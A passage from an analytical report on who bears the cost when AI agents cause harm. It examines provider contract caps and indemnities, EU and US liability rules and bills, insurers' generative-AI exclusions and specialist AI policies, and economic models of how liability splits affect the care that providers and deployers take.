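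OpenAI's answer contains only its own side's arguments, and no court had accepted them when it was filed. The limit on liability looks like the weaker defence, because California law generally lets minors cancel their contracts and the parents' own claims do not depend on a contract they had made. The teenager's breach could still be evidence that he misused the product or was partly at fault. But a distressed teenager is the kind of user Klyman had warned might be unable to comply.

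### How the bill can return to the retailer

A rule that protects the injured person often doesn't decide which company finally pays. Article 15 of the European Union's directive voids limits on liability only "in relation to the injured person". A company that compensates that person can then seek recourse, meaning full or partial repayment, from any other company that was also liable. National law governs that claim, and the contract between the companies may change the outcome.

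Suppose the shopper with the burned lamp wins $400,000, and a court finds the provider and the retailer equally responsible. The provider's contract has a customer indemnity and cap like Anthropic's. The indemnity covers claims related to inputs, such as the shopper's question. The table assumes that the indemnity applies and the cap also limits what the retailer can recover from the provider.

| Who pays the shopper first | Final cost without the contract terms | Final cost with them |
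|---|---|---|
| Provider | $200,000 each | Provider nothing, retailer $400,000 |
| Retailer | $200,000 each | Provider at most $60,000, retailer at least $340,000 |

The shopper receives $400,000 in every case. The law makes the provider liable to her, but the contract shifts most or all of the cost back to the retailer.

The provider can lose this protection. Anthropic's indemnity excludes claims to the extent that they arise from Anthropic's own violations of law, so the retailer would look for a mandatory safety rule that the model failed to meet. California's Section 1668 sets another limit. It covers contracts that exempt someone "directly or indirectly", and an indemnity for deliberate harm has much the same effect as a release. A provider that wilfully injured someone probably could not make the retailer pay, even under an indemnity as broad as OpenAI's in 2025. Neither limit helps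 the retailer much if the provider was only careless.

The directive includes one rule about contracts that waive recourse, which lets a manufacturer agree not to seek repayment from a small software company whose component it uses. The size test counts linked and partner companies, and the big AI providers are far too large to qualify.

The retailer could argue that lawmakers who allowed this waiver for small companies meant to deny it to large ones. The provider would answer that Article 15 protects only the injured person and that the directive otherwise leaves recourse to national law. The provider's reading fits the text better, but it means that the waiver rule intended for small software companies adds little, because a large provider can get similar protection from an ordinary cap or indemnity wherever national law permits.

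### Bills that would change who finally pays

The most direct solution is to void the indemnity. The Future of Life Institute (2026) proposes this in a model bill, a draft for legislators to adopt. The bill would void contracts that make others indemnify a frontier developer, and it would bar the developer from using forced arbitration or liability waivers. It would exempt deployers from its new strict liability but leave existing negligence law in place, so a retailer that ignored an obvious danger could still have to pay.

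The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would apply product liability to AI systems and stop developers from using contracts to waive rights or unreasonably limit their liability for harm. Courts would then have to decide whether a cap of one year's fees is unreasonable, and whether an indemnity counts as a limit on liability, since a developer with an indemnity remains fully liable to an injured third party and recovers the money afterwards.

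Other lawmakers want to reduce developers' exposure. VentureBeat (2025) describes the RISE Act, a bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis that would shield AI developers from liability if they disclosed information about how they train their models and what the models are meant to do. The shield would leave the retailer worse off if it meant injured people could sue only the deployer.

The SAFE AI Act would move liability towards developers again by making them liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026). It was only a discussion draft as of early December 2026. A rule like this could help the woman with the lamp, since she could sue a company that can afford to pay. The developer could still try to recover the money from the retailer unless the final text also restricted indemnities.

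## Working out who pays when an agent fails

Suppose the retailer has grown and has paid its provider $300,000 over the past year. An update makes its agent refund orders that nobody returned. The agent also starts pasting other shoppers' names, addresses and purchases into its replies. By the time the retailer switches it off, the agent has issued $400,000 in refunds that the retailer can't recover, and the retailer loses another $1.6 million in profit as shoppers stay away. The customers whose records leaked claim $3 million, bringing the total to $5 million. For simplicity, assume that outside claims succeed in full, and leave out lawyers' fees.

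### Tracing the loss

The provider's terms match Anthropic's, so the provider broke no promise to the retailer over the wrong refunds. The retailer seems to have a better claim under the provider's duty of confidentiality, because the terms treat everything the retailer sends to the model, and everything the model returns, as the retailer's confidential information. The retailer could argue that the provider failed to protect that information when the model showed one shopper another's address. The provider would answer that it returned the text only to the retailer, whose own software passed it on. The provider's argument seems stronger, so the retailer probably recovers nothing.

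If an arbitrator did find a breach, the exclusion of consequential damages would remove the $1.6 million of lost profit. If the breach caused the $0.4 million of refunds and they count as a direct loss, they alone would exceed the cap of one year's fees, and the retailer would get $300,000, or 6% of the total. A breach of confidentiality would explain only the leak, and the retailer would then have to show that its customers' claims were also a direct loss.

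The claim may not be worth bringing. The retailer has to give notice and allow 45 days for negotiation before it can start arbitration. It has also waived the right to join a class action, so it can't easily share the cost with other retailers hurt by the same update. A one-in-five chance of winning $300,000 is worth $60,000 on average, and the lawyers could easily cost more.

### Changing one fact at a time

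If a publisher, rather than the customers, claims the $3.0 million for copied buying guides, the provider has to defend the retailer and pay the judgment, and the cap does not apply. The retailer bears only its own $2.0 million loss. The provider's share rises from at most 6% to 60%, although the retailer has bought the same service.

If the retailer had switched off a filter, the customers' claims would be unaffected, because it had no protection against those anyway. The publisher's claim could turn out very differently, depending on the provider's terms. Anthropic's terms contain no filter condition, so a provider with the same terms would still pay unless it could show that the retailer should have known the text was infringing. Under OpenAI's or Microsoft's conditions, the retailer would probably lose the indemnity and bear the full $5.0 million.

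In another version, the retailer has broken the usage policy, and the customers sue the provider and win. The customer indemnity lets the provider pass the whole $3.0 million to the retailer, again without a cap. The retailer chooses the lawyers and runs the defence, because the terms give that right to whichever party is paying. The indemnity also covers claims over the retailer's own data, so it would apply even without the breach.

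If the retailer has only $1.0 million left after absorbing its own losses, customers who sue it collect only $1.0 million of their $3.0 million in losses between them. If they can successfully sue the provider, they collect the full $3.0 million, and the provider recovers only $1.0 million from the retailer under its indemnity.

| Situation | Retailer bears | Provider bears | Customers bear |
|---|---|---|---|
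| The provider broke no promise | $5.0 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| The provider broke a promise about refunds | $4.7 million | $0.3 million | Nothing |
| The $3.0 million claim is for copyright | $2.0 million | $3.0 million | Nothing |
| Copyright claim, filter off, terms like Anthropic's | $2.0 million | $3.0 million | Nothing |
| Copyright claim, filter off, terms like OpenAI's or Microsoft's | $5.0 million | Nothing | Nothing |
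| The retailer broke the usage policy and customers sue the provider | $5.0 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| The retailer has $1.0 million left and customers sue it | $3.0 million | Nothing | $2.0 million |
| The retailer has $1.0 million left and customers sue the provider | $3.0 million | $2.0 million | Nothing |

The provider pays a large sum only when the claim concerns copyright, or when the customers can sue the provider and the retailer can't reimburse it. How carefully the provider tested the update hardly affects the result, unless the testing was bad enough to break a law or count as gross negligence.

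### What the retailer's existing insurance might pay

A business like this usually carries general liability insurance, which mainly covers injuries and property damage it causes to others. It may also have a cyber policy for data breaches and network failures. Neither fits the wrong refunds well. General liability insurance doesn't replace money the retailer itself loses. *The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts*, an article by the US law firm Honigman, describes cyber policies as focused on breaches and network security, not on AI that performs badly. Insurance for technology companies' professional mistakes probably doesn't help either, because the retailer uses technology but doesn't sell it.

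The claim for the leaked records is more promising. In October 2025, the Geneva Association, a think tank funded by insurers, compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight types of corporate insurance. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reproduces the results. Of the 112 combinations, 90 were excluded. That count overstates the problem because it includes combinations nobody expects to be covered, such as a patent dispute under an employment policy. Cover for privacy breaches involving AI was still available under separate cyber policies. Cover for the loss of financial assets required a crime policy, which most companies don't have.

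Cyber insurance may also replace some of the lost profit. Jones Day (2026), another law firm, thinks that cyber or property policies may cover business interruption involving AI. If the policy is worded favourably, the retailer could therefore insure most of the $5.0 million. Unfavourable wording may be easy to miss. CSIS reports advice that security chiefs should check how their policies define "user", because a definition limited to employees and contractors might exclude an agent that acted on its own.

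### The exclusions of 2025 and 2026

Until recently, most policies didn't mention AI, so insurers covered many AI losses without having priced them. Insurance lawyers call this "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares it with the "silent cyber" problem of twenty years ago, when ordinary policies turned out to cover hacking losses. Insurers responded by excluding those losses and selling separate cyber policies.

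The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, drafts standard wording that many US insurers use. In July 2025 it published a set of generative AI exclusions that insurers could attach to policies from January 2026. Three apply to general liability insurance, according to Verisk's description in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). Form CG 40 47, the broadest, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising out of generative AI. CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from separate cover for products and completed work.

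The definition of generative AI includes any machine-learning model that can create "content or responses", as Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion* quotes it, so it clearly includes the retailer's agent. The effect on the retailer depends on the harm:

| Harm | Effect of CG 40 47 |
|---|---|
| The shopper burned after the agent recommended the wrong bulb | The insurer can refuse to cover her claim |
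| Leaked customer records | The retailer loses a possible argument for cover, since "personal and advertising injury" usually includes some breaches of privacy |
| A publisher's claim over a copied buying guide | The retailer loses cover it might have had if the guide counted as advertising |
| Wrong refunds and lost profit | None, because general liability insurance did not cover them anyway |

The words "arising out of" could make the exclusion very broad. Matt Levin of the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage gives the example of a contractor who uses AI only for a single estimate on a job. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply. Rosanes (2026) reports this example in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, along with the best available count of the exclusions. Trades Coverage found 4,078 state-level filings for generative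 AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. A year earlier there had been none.

Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that W. R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed by April 2026 to use the ISO forms or their own equivalents. The headline refers to policies, but the figures are for filings, and an insurer can make the same filing in dozens of states and then never use the form. CSIS notes, for example, that AIG told regulators it had no current plans to apply its exclusion. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, told Jergler in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

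State insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI losses by April 2026, according to an investigation by The Information that CSIS cites. Berkley also wrote a much broader exclusion, for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, the retailer could lose its cover if a customer merely alleged that AI was involved. Verisk confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting exclusions specifically for AI agents.

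John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). The retailer's cover can also shrink even if no clause has AI in its title. The law firm Fenwick advises businesses to look for changes in definitions, base forms and application questions.

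### Policies written for AI

Some insurers now sell the cover that others are removing. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 products and endorsements that explicitly cover some AI losses. Armilla, which sells policies backed by insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million. Either limit would be more than enough for the retailer's $5.0 million, if the policy covered the losses involved.

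Leung and colleagues had three people compare the products with 55 kinds of AI threat. Of the entries with any visible market position, 53% showed a claim to cover the threat. The researchers warn that this is an upper bound, because they relied on insurers' public statements and counted a loss as covered if a product page named it, whatever the policy itself provided.

The closest match to the retailer's loss is a policy that the insurer Cowbell launched in November 2026 for small and medium-sized US businesses. According to *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026), the policy can apply when an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval, exposes data or produces inaccurate output. It covers the business's own losses and claims by outsiders. One of Cowbell's examples is an accounts agent that pays cancelled orders without human sign-off.

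The retailer would still need to read the policy closely, because it covers direct transaction losses only if they are linked to manipulation, unapproved actions or failed controls. If the retailer had let the agent approve refunds alone and set no daily limit, Cowbell could argue that no approval was missing and no control had failed. The retailer would answer that a wrong refund is an inaccurate output. Bacudo's list of outside claims includes copyright, discrimination and injury, but not privacy, so the retailer should also ask whether the policy covers the $3.0 million.

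Cowbell sells the policy on a "non-admitted" basis, which means state regulators have not approved its wording or price. If a non-admitted insurer fails, state guarantee funds usually don't pay its customers' claims. Rosanes reported in August that no admitted product filled the gap left by the exclusions.

Other policies fit the retailer less well. The insurer AXA XL added generative AI to its cyber cover in October 2024, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own models. CSIS notes that this excludes businesses that use a service such as ChatGPT. Munich Re, which has insured model performance since 2018, agrees a target accuracy or error rate with the buyer and pays if the model misses it. That would suit a provider that wanted to offer a warranty and insure against the cost.

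### Whether insurers ask for tests or controls

Specialist insurers often examine AI tools, or the controls on them, when deciding whether to offer cover. AIUC ties its cover to an audit against AIUC-1, its own safety standard for agents. Munich Re evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool before insuring its performance. Cowbell scores applicants on how well they monitor their AI tools, how much authority the tools have and what controls govern them. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a startup that raised $10 million in October 2026, wants to go further by monitoring every agent a company runs and blocking bad actions.

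Ordinary insurers know much less about their customers. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in its market in mid-2025 and found that insurers collected little data on how customers used AI. It said many of the answers rested on opinion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in a survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in a separate survey reported mature governance of autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that underwriters are too relaxed.

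### When insurance strengthens care and when it weakens it

Suppose the $5.0 million loss has a 2% chance of happening each year. A daily refund limit, restricted access to records and regular spot checks would cut the chance to 1% and cost $20,000 a year. For an uninsured retailer with enough money to pay every claim, they would reduce expected losses by $50,000 a year, so they are worth the money.

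If an insurer covers the entire loss for a flat $90,000, whatever the retailer does, the controls cost the retailer $20,000 and save it nothing, so the rational choice is to drop them. If the insurer instead charges 20% more than the expected loss, the premium is $120,000 without the controls and $60,000 with them. Spending $20,000 on controls then saves the retailer $60,000, a slightly stronger incentive than it had without insurance.

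The effect is larger for the retailer with only $1.0 million left after its own losses. Uninsured, it risks $3.0 million at most, since its customers would absorb the rest, so the controls save it only $30,000 a year. A premium based on the full $5.0 million makes it pay in advance for harm that it could otherwise leave with them. (Such a retailer also has less reason to buy the policy, unless a business partner or the law requires it.)

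A deductible, the part of a loss that the retailer pays itself, also preserves some incentive to use the controls. In this example, if the premium were the same with or without the controls, the deductible would have to exceed $2.0 million before they paid for themselves. Few small businesses could afford that, so most of the incentive has to come from charging careful retailers a lower premium, and the insurer has to be able to identify them. It can verify a refund limit in the payment software fairly easily, but it will have more trouble checking whether a clerk really examines ten refunds a day.

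Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff concluded in 2025 that insurers had competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security. Insurers set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. By routinely reimbursing ransom payments, they may also have helped finance the criminals. CSIS, which summarises the study, blames insurers' inability to see inside customers' systems, and wants governments to license independent organisations to check AI systems.

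An insurer that sets the standard, tests the agent and sells the policy has a conflict of interest, because a lenient test brings in more customers. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* similarly objects that Armilla's and AIUC's test results are not independent data. The conflict is milder when the insurer pays claims from its own money, since lenient tests would eventually cost it more than they earned. But many of the specialists are agencies that sell policies backed by other companies' capital.

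### The evidence on premiums and claims

There is little public evidence on claims. Honigman cites early reports that one in five commercial insurers had an AI-related loss in 2025, and that insurance fully covered only about half of those losses. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, cites a survey by the broker Gallagher in which one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already suffered AI losses. Neither figure gives the size of the losses or the number of AI users who had none, and an insurer needs both to set a price.

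Known losses vary widely. CSIS compares the C$812 that Air Canada paid over its chatbot with Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Lawsuits involving generative AI in the United States grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to the insurance agency Testudo, but AI use also grew very quickly, so the increase is weak evidence of how risky AI is per user.

Insurance prices are even harder to find. Leung and colleagues' table of 26 products and exclusions gives dollar limits for two policies but no premiums. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% extra for explicit generative AI cover. This is evidence of demand, but it doesn't show how much the risk costs.

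Trout and colleagues propose using performance test scores in place of the missing claims history. Past claims would go out of date quickly anyway, because by their figures the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. But the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re had warned a month earlier, in June 2026, that current evaluation methods "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose". A writer in Insurance Thought Leadership had seen no public demonstration that test scores predict the frequency and cost of real losses. Until there is one, premiums based on test scores may reward agents that do well on tests rather than agents that cause fewer or smaller losses.

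The report by Trout and colleagues estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents is in policies that don't mention agents. Employees of AIUC led the work, and the company sells insurance for agents, so it gains if businesses worry about gaps in their cover. Some people in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. But several of the largest American insurers have filed the exclusions, and the filings are public.

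### How far insurance reaches the provider

An insurer that pays the retailer can usually take over the retailer's claim against the provider. The contract would still lack the warranty and cap the provider's liability, so the insurer would probably recover nothing, and at most $300,000. Insurance can therefore cover the retailer's loss without giving the provider any more reason to test its updates.

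The retailer's policy may not cover a bad update. An update that breaks one agent could break thousands on the same day, and three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. They advise insurers to exclude risks like this for now, such as failures of upstream model providers. The retailer would then be covered for its own configuration mistakes but not for the provider's, which it has the least power to prevent.

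Insurance premiums could still put some pressure on the provider. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers adjust premiums for a system's specifications and safeguards. If those adjustments reflected the choice of model, a retailer that chose a safer model would pay less for insurance. A provider could then win customers by testing its updates well, even if it never warranted the result.

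## Testing whether the allocation changes anyone's care

A provider that pays for almost none of the damage may still have reason to prevent it, because customers will pay more for a safer model. If they pay enough, liability disclaimers and caps change the price of the model but not its safety. This argument, which comes from the economist Ronald Coase, is the most serious objection to the idea that AI contracts discourage providers from preventing damage.

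### Coase's argument

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, imagined a cattle-raiser whose steers stray onto a neighbour's farm. A third steer would destroy another $3 of crops a year. If the cattle-raiser has to pay for the damage, the third steer costs him $3. If he doesn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to keep only two, and he gives up that money by keeping the third. The steer costs him $3 under either rule, so he keeps the same number.

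Economists call the general result the Coase theorem. In Medema's (2020) modern version, rational people will use resources efficiently whoever holds the legal rights at the start, provided bargaining is free. The efficient outcome will be the same whoever starts with the rights only under further conditions, one of which is that a lack of money doesn't limit anyone's bids.

Koichi Hamada was one of the first scholars to apply this reasoning to dangerous products, in 1976, according to Hua and Spier's *Product Safety, Contracts, and Liability* (2019). If buyers can see how safe a product is, they pay more for a safer one, and the law doesn't need to make the seller liable. The reasoning suits a provider and a deployer better than a farmer and a cattle-raiser, because the two companies already have a contract and a price they can adjust.

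### One provider and a hundred deployers

Suppose a provider serves 100 deployers. Each can run a check on its agent for $5,000 a year. With the check, a deployer has a 5% chance each year of an accident that costs $2 million, so its expected loss is $100,000. Without it, the chance is 6% and the expected loss is $120,000.

The provider can fix a weakness in the model for $1 million a year. The fix cuts every deployer's chance of an accident by 2.5 percentage points, which saves each one $50,000 whether or not it runs the check. A deployer could get the same protection from its own filter, but the filter costs $60,000, so none buys it.

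| Who bears the losses | Provider makes the fix | Deployers run the check | Total yearly cost of accidents and precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployers, and customers pay nothing extra for safety | No | Yes | $10.5 million |
| Provider, in full | Yes | No | $8.0 million |
| Either, if both take care | Yes | Yes | $6.5 million |

When the provider bears all the losses, the deployers drop the check because it costs them $5,000 and saves them nothing. That wastes $1.5 million a year, compared with $4.0 million when the deployers bear the losses.

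If Coase's assumptions held, the total would be $6.5 million under either rule. If the deployers bear the losses, each would pay up to $50,000 more for a fixed model, and the fix costs the provider only $10,000 per deployer. With a $30,000 price increase, the provider gains $2 million a year and each deployer saves $20,000. If the provider bears the losses instead, it makes the fix anyway. It then offers each deployer a discount for running the check, which costs the deployer $5,000 and saves the provider $20,000.

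The fix costs $1 million and saves $5 million, so the provider will make it unprompted once it captures 20% of the saving. It would capture that much if all 100 deployers paid $10,000 more, or if 20 of them paid $50,000 more. The damages it avoids and the customers it keeps by making the fix also count toward the 20%.

This gives a rough test of whether reputation is enough. The fix prevents an average of 2.5 accidents a year, so it pays for itself if each accident costs the provider $400,000. The retailer with the bad weekend paid $60,000 a year. Even if all of that were profit, the provider would have to lose nearly seven years of the retailer's fees to reach $400,000. A widely reported accident might drive away enough other customers to cover the rest, but most companies would rather keep their accidents quiet.

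When the companies can't reach the best result by bargaining, the contract or the law has to determine who pays. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea of placing liability on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. In 1972 he and Jon Hirschoff proposed a test that requires less of a court. The court identifies the party best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison.

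In the example, the provider can achieve for $10,000 per deployer what a filter achieves for $60,000, so the provider is the least-cost avoider for that half of the loss. Only the deployers can run the check. One accident can therefore have two least-cost avoiders, and a clause that assigns the whole loss to one leaves the other no reason to act.

### When customers cannot see what they are buying

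Coase called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side keeps it. A provider and a deployer have already done most of this, but the deployer has great trouble checking how safe the model is.

Hua and Spier analyse a seller that takes the order first and then decides how safe to make the product, when buyers can't tell the difference. The seller chooses the level of safety that minimises the sum of its production costs and the damages it expects to pay. If the contract provides for no damages, extra safety only adds to the seller's costs. In the example, the provider could promise the fix, collect an extra $3 million from its customers and save $1 million by not doing the work. Deployers who expect this won't pay extra, so even an honest provider can't recover the cost of the fix.

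Deployers learn slowly from experience. A deployer that runs the check has an accident about once every 20 years without the fix and about once every 40 with it. Even if all 100 pooled their records, they would be comparing about five accidents a year with two or three. Ruling out luck would take several years, and the provider would probably have replaced the model by then.

A warranty can make up for what the buyer can't see. If the provider pays half of every loss, skipping the fix saves it $1 million but costs it $2.5 million in damages, so a deployer can believe the promise without inspecting anything. *Warranties* (Wehrt 1998) reviews the economic literature on this point. A reliable seller expects fewer claims, so a warranty costs it less than it would cost an unreliable seller, and buyers can treat the warranty as evidence of quality.

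Wehrt's review suggests why so few AI providers offer a warranty. Some flaws arise in manufacture and affect a few units, while others are part of the design and affect every unit. A seller that knows about a design flaw won't offer a warranty, because all its customers might claim. Every customer of an AI provider uses the same model, so a weakness in it is much more like a design flaw. That is an understandable reason for a provider to refuse, but it doesn't help the deployer find out whether the provider made the fix.

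Deployers may also underestimate how likely accidents are. According to Wehrt, Michael Spence showed in 1977 that a competitive market offers no warranties if buyers who are indifferent to risk consistently underestimate how often products fail. Suppose the deployers think accidents are a third as likely as they are. With the fix and the check, they would expect to lose about $17,000 a year when the true figure is $50,000. No provider could afford to sell them full cover at a price they would accept.

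Deployers would still buy a visible fix, because they would value it at about $17,000 and it costs $10,000. If they thought accidents were a tenth as likely as they are, they would value the fix at $5,000 and the check at $2,000, and neither would happen. Coase's argument can therefore hold when deployers are moderately optimistic, but not when they are extremely optimistic.

### When nobody reads the terms

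The law professor George Priest made the best-known case for trusting the terms that sellers write. In a 1981 article, he described a warranty as dividing care between manufacturer and buyer, covering the losses that the manufacturer can prevent or repair more cheaply and excluding those that the buyer can. Refrigerator warranties, for example, exclude dislodged shelves because the owner can put a shelf back for less than it costs to send a repairer.

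Priest tested this against 62 product warranties from 1974. He reasoned that if manufacturers were exploiting their customers, those with more market power would offer less cover, but he found no such pattern. He argued that warranties exclude consequential damages because covering them would make low-risk buyers pay for high-risk ones. AI providers can make the same argument about the company that tags photographs.

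Whitford (1982), in *Comment on A Theory of the Consumer Product Warranty*, accepted that Priest's theory explains some of what warranties contain, but not all of it. Priest had conceded that consumers usually don't know the terms when they buy. Two-thirds of the warranties he studied made the customer pay to ship a defective product to a service centre. Priest suggested that this saved money for customers who lived nearby. Whitford replied that manufacturers might include the clause because customers don't notice it and because it discourages claims. Priest had little of the product information that could have settled the question.

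AI contracts support both theories. The copyright indemnity looks like Priest's division of care, since the provider is responsible for its training data and the deployer has to leave the filter on. But the contracts give no warranty about updates, which fits his theory badly because no deployer can test a model before the provider releases it.

Whitford also summarises a theory that buyers treat warranties as a signal of quality, so sellers match the industry standard on prominent terms and protect themselves in obscure ones. The theory fits fairly well with the indemnities that providers publicly announced in 2023 and the exclusions for modified or combined output, which customers have to look for.

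Business buyers are more likely than consumers to read a contract. Priest argued that a few informed buyers can improve the terms for everyone, because sellers compete for their business. But large AI customers can ask for better terms in private, and the effect is weaker if a provider can grant them without changing its standard contract.

### When both sides' care matters

Priest's division is straightforward if each kind of failure has one party who could have prevented it. Wehrt objects that some failures depend on both parties. Whether a car engine breaks down depends on how well it was made and how sensibly it is driven, so a warranty that puts the whole risk on either the manufacturer or the driver will make the other careless.

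Cooper and Ross call two-sided moral hazard "double moral hazard" in *An Intertemporal Model of Warranties* (1988). Their earlier paper, *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard* (1985), uses the problem to help explain why warranties cover only part of a loss.

No split of the loss from an accident gives both the provider and the deployer the full incentive to prevent it. If the loss is L and the provider pays w of it, preventing the accident saves the provider w and the deployer L − w. Each would need to save the full L to have exactly the right incentive, but their savings add up to only L.

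However, the provider and deployer may not each need to bear the full loss to have a reason to act. A precaution is worthwhile for a party whose share of the loss is at least the precaution's cost divided by the amount it saves. The provider has a reason to make the fix if it bears at least 20% of each loss. The check costs $5,000 and saves $20,000, so the deployer has a reason to do it if it bears at least 25%. Any contract that leaves the provider with between 20% and 75% of each loss therefore gives both a reason to act, which brings the total down to $6.5 million even if neither can observe the other.

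No split of the loss can motivate every worthwhile precaution when the shares required add up to more than 100%. Suppose each deployer could also run a second check, which costs $13,000 and saves $15,000. It will do so only if it bears at least 87% of the loss, but the provider must bear 20% to make its fix. Those shares total 107%, so the contract can secure only one of the two precautions. Losing the second check wastes $200,000 a year across all the deployers, while losing the fix wastes $4 million, so the better contract still gives the provider its 20%.

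This calculation can also be used to judge a liability cap. If the provider had warranted that the model would approve only proper refunds, a $60,000 cap would have left it with 32% of the retailer's $190,000 loss, which is within the range that works in the example. For the larger retailer, which lost $5.0 million, a $300,000 cap would have left the provider with only 6%. A cap of one year's fees can therefore preserve a useful incentive when losses are modest, provided the contract contains a promise to which the cap applies. The share also depends on how many customers claim and win. If only one in five did, the 32% would fall to about 6%.

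A contract can do better than a fixed split if the deployer can prove that it took care. The provider could pay the whole loss unless the deployer skipped the check. Some copyright indemnities work similarly, applying only if the deployer leaves a filter on.

### When the deployer cannot pay

Suppose now that the $2 million loss falls on outsiders, such as customers whose addresses an agent leaks. They have no part in setting the model's price. They are also too scattered to offer the provider money for a fix, and most don't know they are at risk. The companies will consider these losses only if the outsiders can sue.

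Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, support making only the user pay for harm to others, as long as the user can afford to. Such a user takes proper care, pays extra for a safer product, and stops using the product where the harm outweighs the benefit. This is probably the best theoretical defence of contracts that make the deployer pay third-party claims, but Hay and Spier assume that users can see how safe the product is.

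The result also changes if the user is judgment-proof. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. Since he can't lose more than he has, he treats the accident as if it cost $30,000.

Suppose each of the 100 deployers has only $300,000. The check lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point. That is worth $3,000 to a deployer that can lose at most $300,000, so it won't spend $5,000 on the check. The fix is worth $7,500 to each deployer, less than the $10,000 it would cost the provider to supply it. Nobody takes either precaution, even if everyone can see how safe the model is and bargaining is free. The accidents cost an average of $12 million a year, of which the deployers pay $1.8 million and the victims bear $10.2 million.

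Shavell points out that such companies also take on too much risky work. A deployer that earns $50,000 a year from its agent and expects to pay $18,000 in damages will keep running it, even though the agent does $120,000 of harm.

A negligence rule, under which the deployer pays only if it was careless, works better than liability for every accident. The deployer can spend $5,000 on the check and owe nothing, or skip it and expect to pay $18,000, so it runs the check. But a deployer that owes nothing has no reason to pay for a safer model. The provider would make the fix only if a court might find it negligent too, or if it faced some other pressure.

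Hay and Spier recommend a different rule when users can't pay. The user pays as much of the damages as it can, and the manufacturer pays the rest. Here the deployer would pay $300,000 after an accident and the provider would pay $1.7 million. The fix would save the provider $4.25 million a year, so the provider would make it. The total would fall from $12 million to $8 million, though the deployers would still skip the check. The provider would also gain $17,000 a year from each deployer that ran the check, so it could pay for the checks if it could verify them.

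An AI contract in which the deployer indemnifies the provider can produce almost the same result if the law lets outsiders collect from the provider, because the provider then bears whatever the deployer can't repay. The indemnity therefore does less harm when deployers are poor and outsiders can win against the provider. It does more harm when deployers can repay in full but can't tell a safe model from a dangerous one, because the provider then bears no loss and can't charge more for a safer model.

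Hay and Spier warn that their rule can backfire if customers differ in how much harm they cause. The provider raises its price to cover the average harm, and the customers who care most about price leave first. If those are the safe ones, such as the company that tags photographs, the provider is left with the dangerous ones.

Shavell also discusses extending liability to anyone who can control the injurer and has money to lose. Hay and Spier note that ordinary manufacturers usually can't control a product after the sale. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can monitor use and suspend a customer, which strengthens the case for extending liability to it. Providers have less control when the model runs on someone else's cloud platform.

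Lawmakers could instead require deployers to hold a minimum level of assets or buy insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that an asset requirement may shut out small companies whose work is worth its risks, and that compulsory insurance improves care only if the insurer can observe how careful the company is.

### When the provider has market power

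Hua and Spier describe a problem that remains even if customers can see how safe a product is. A seller with market power that charges everyone the same price sets the product's safety to suit the marginal customer, the one who would leave first if the price rose. That customer may care much less about safety than the average customer does.

Suppose 50 of the deployers are light users that each expect to lose $16,000 a year, and 50 are heavy users that each expect to lose $184,000. The average is still $100,000. The heavy users get far more value from the model, so they would keep using it at a higher price. The fix halves everyone's expected losses, which saves a light user $8,000 a year and a heavy user $92,000.

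To keep the light users, the provider can raise its price by no more than $8,000. That would bring in $800,000, so it won't spend $1 million on the fix, although the fix would save its customers $5 million. It won't offer to cover their losses either. Light users would pay at most $16,000 for full cover, so the provider could collect $1.6 million, but it would have to spend $6 million on the fix and the remaining losses.

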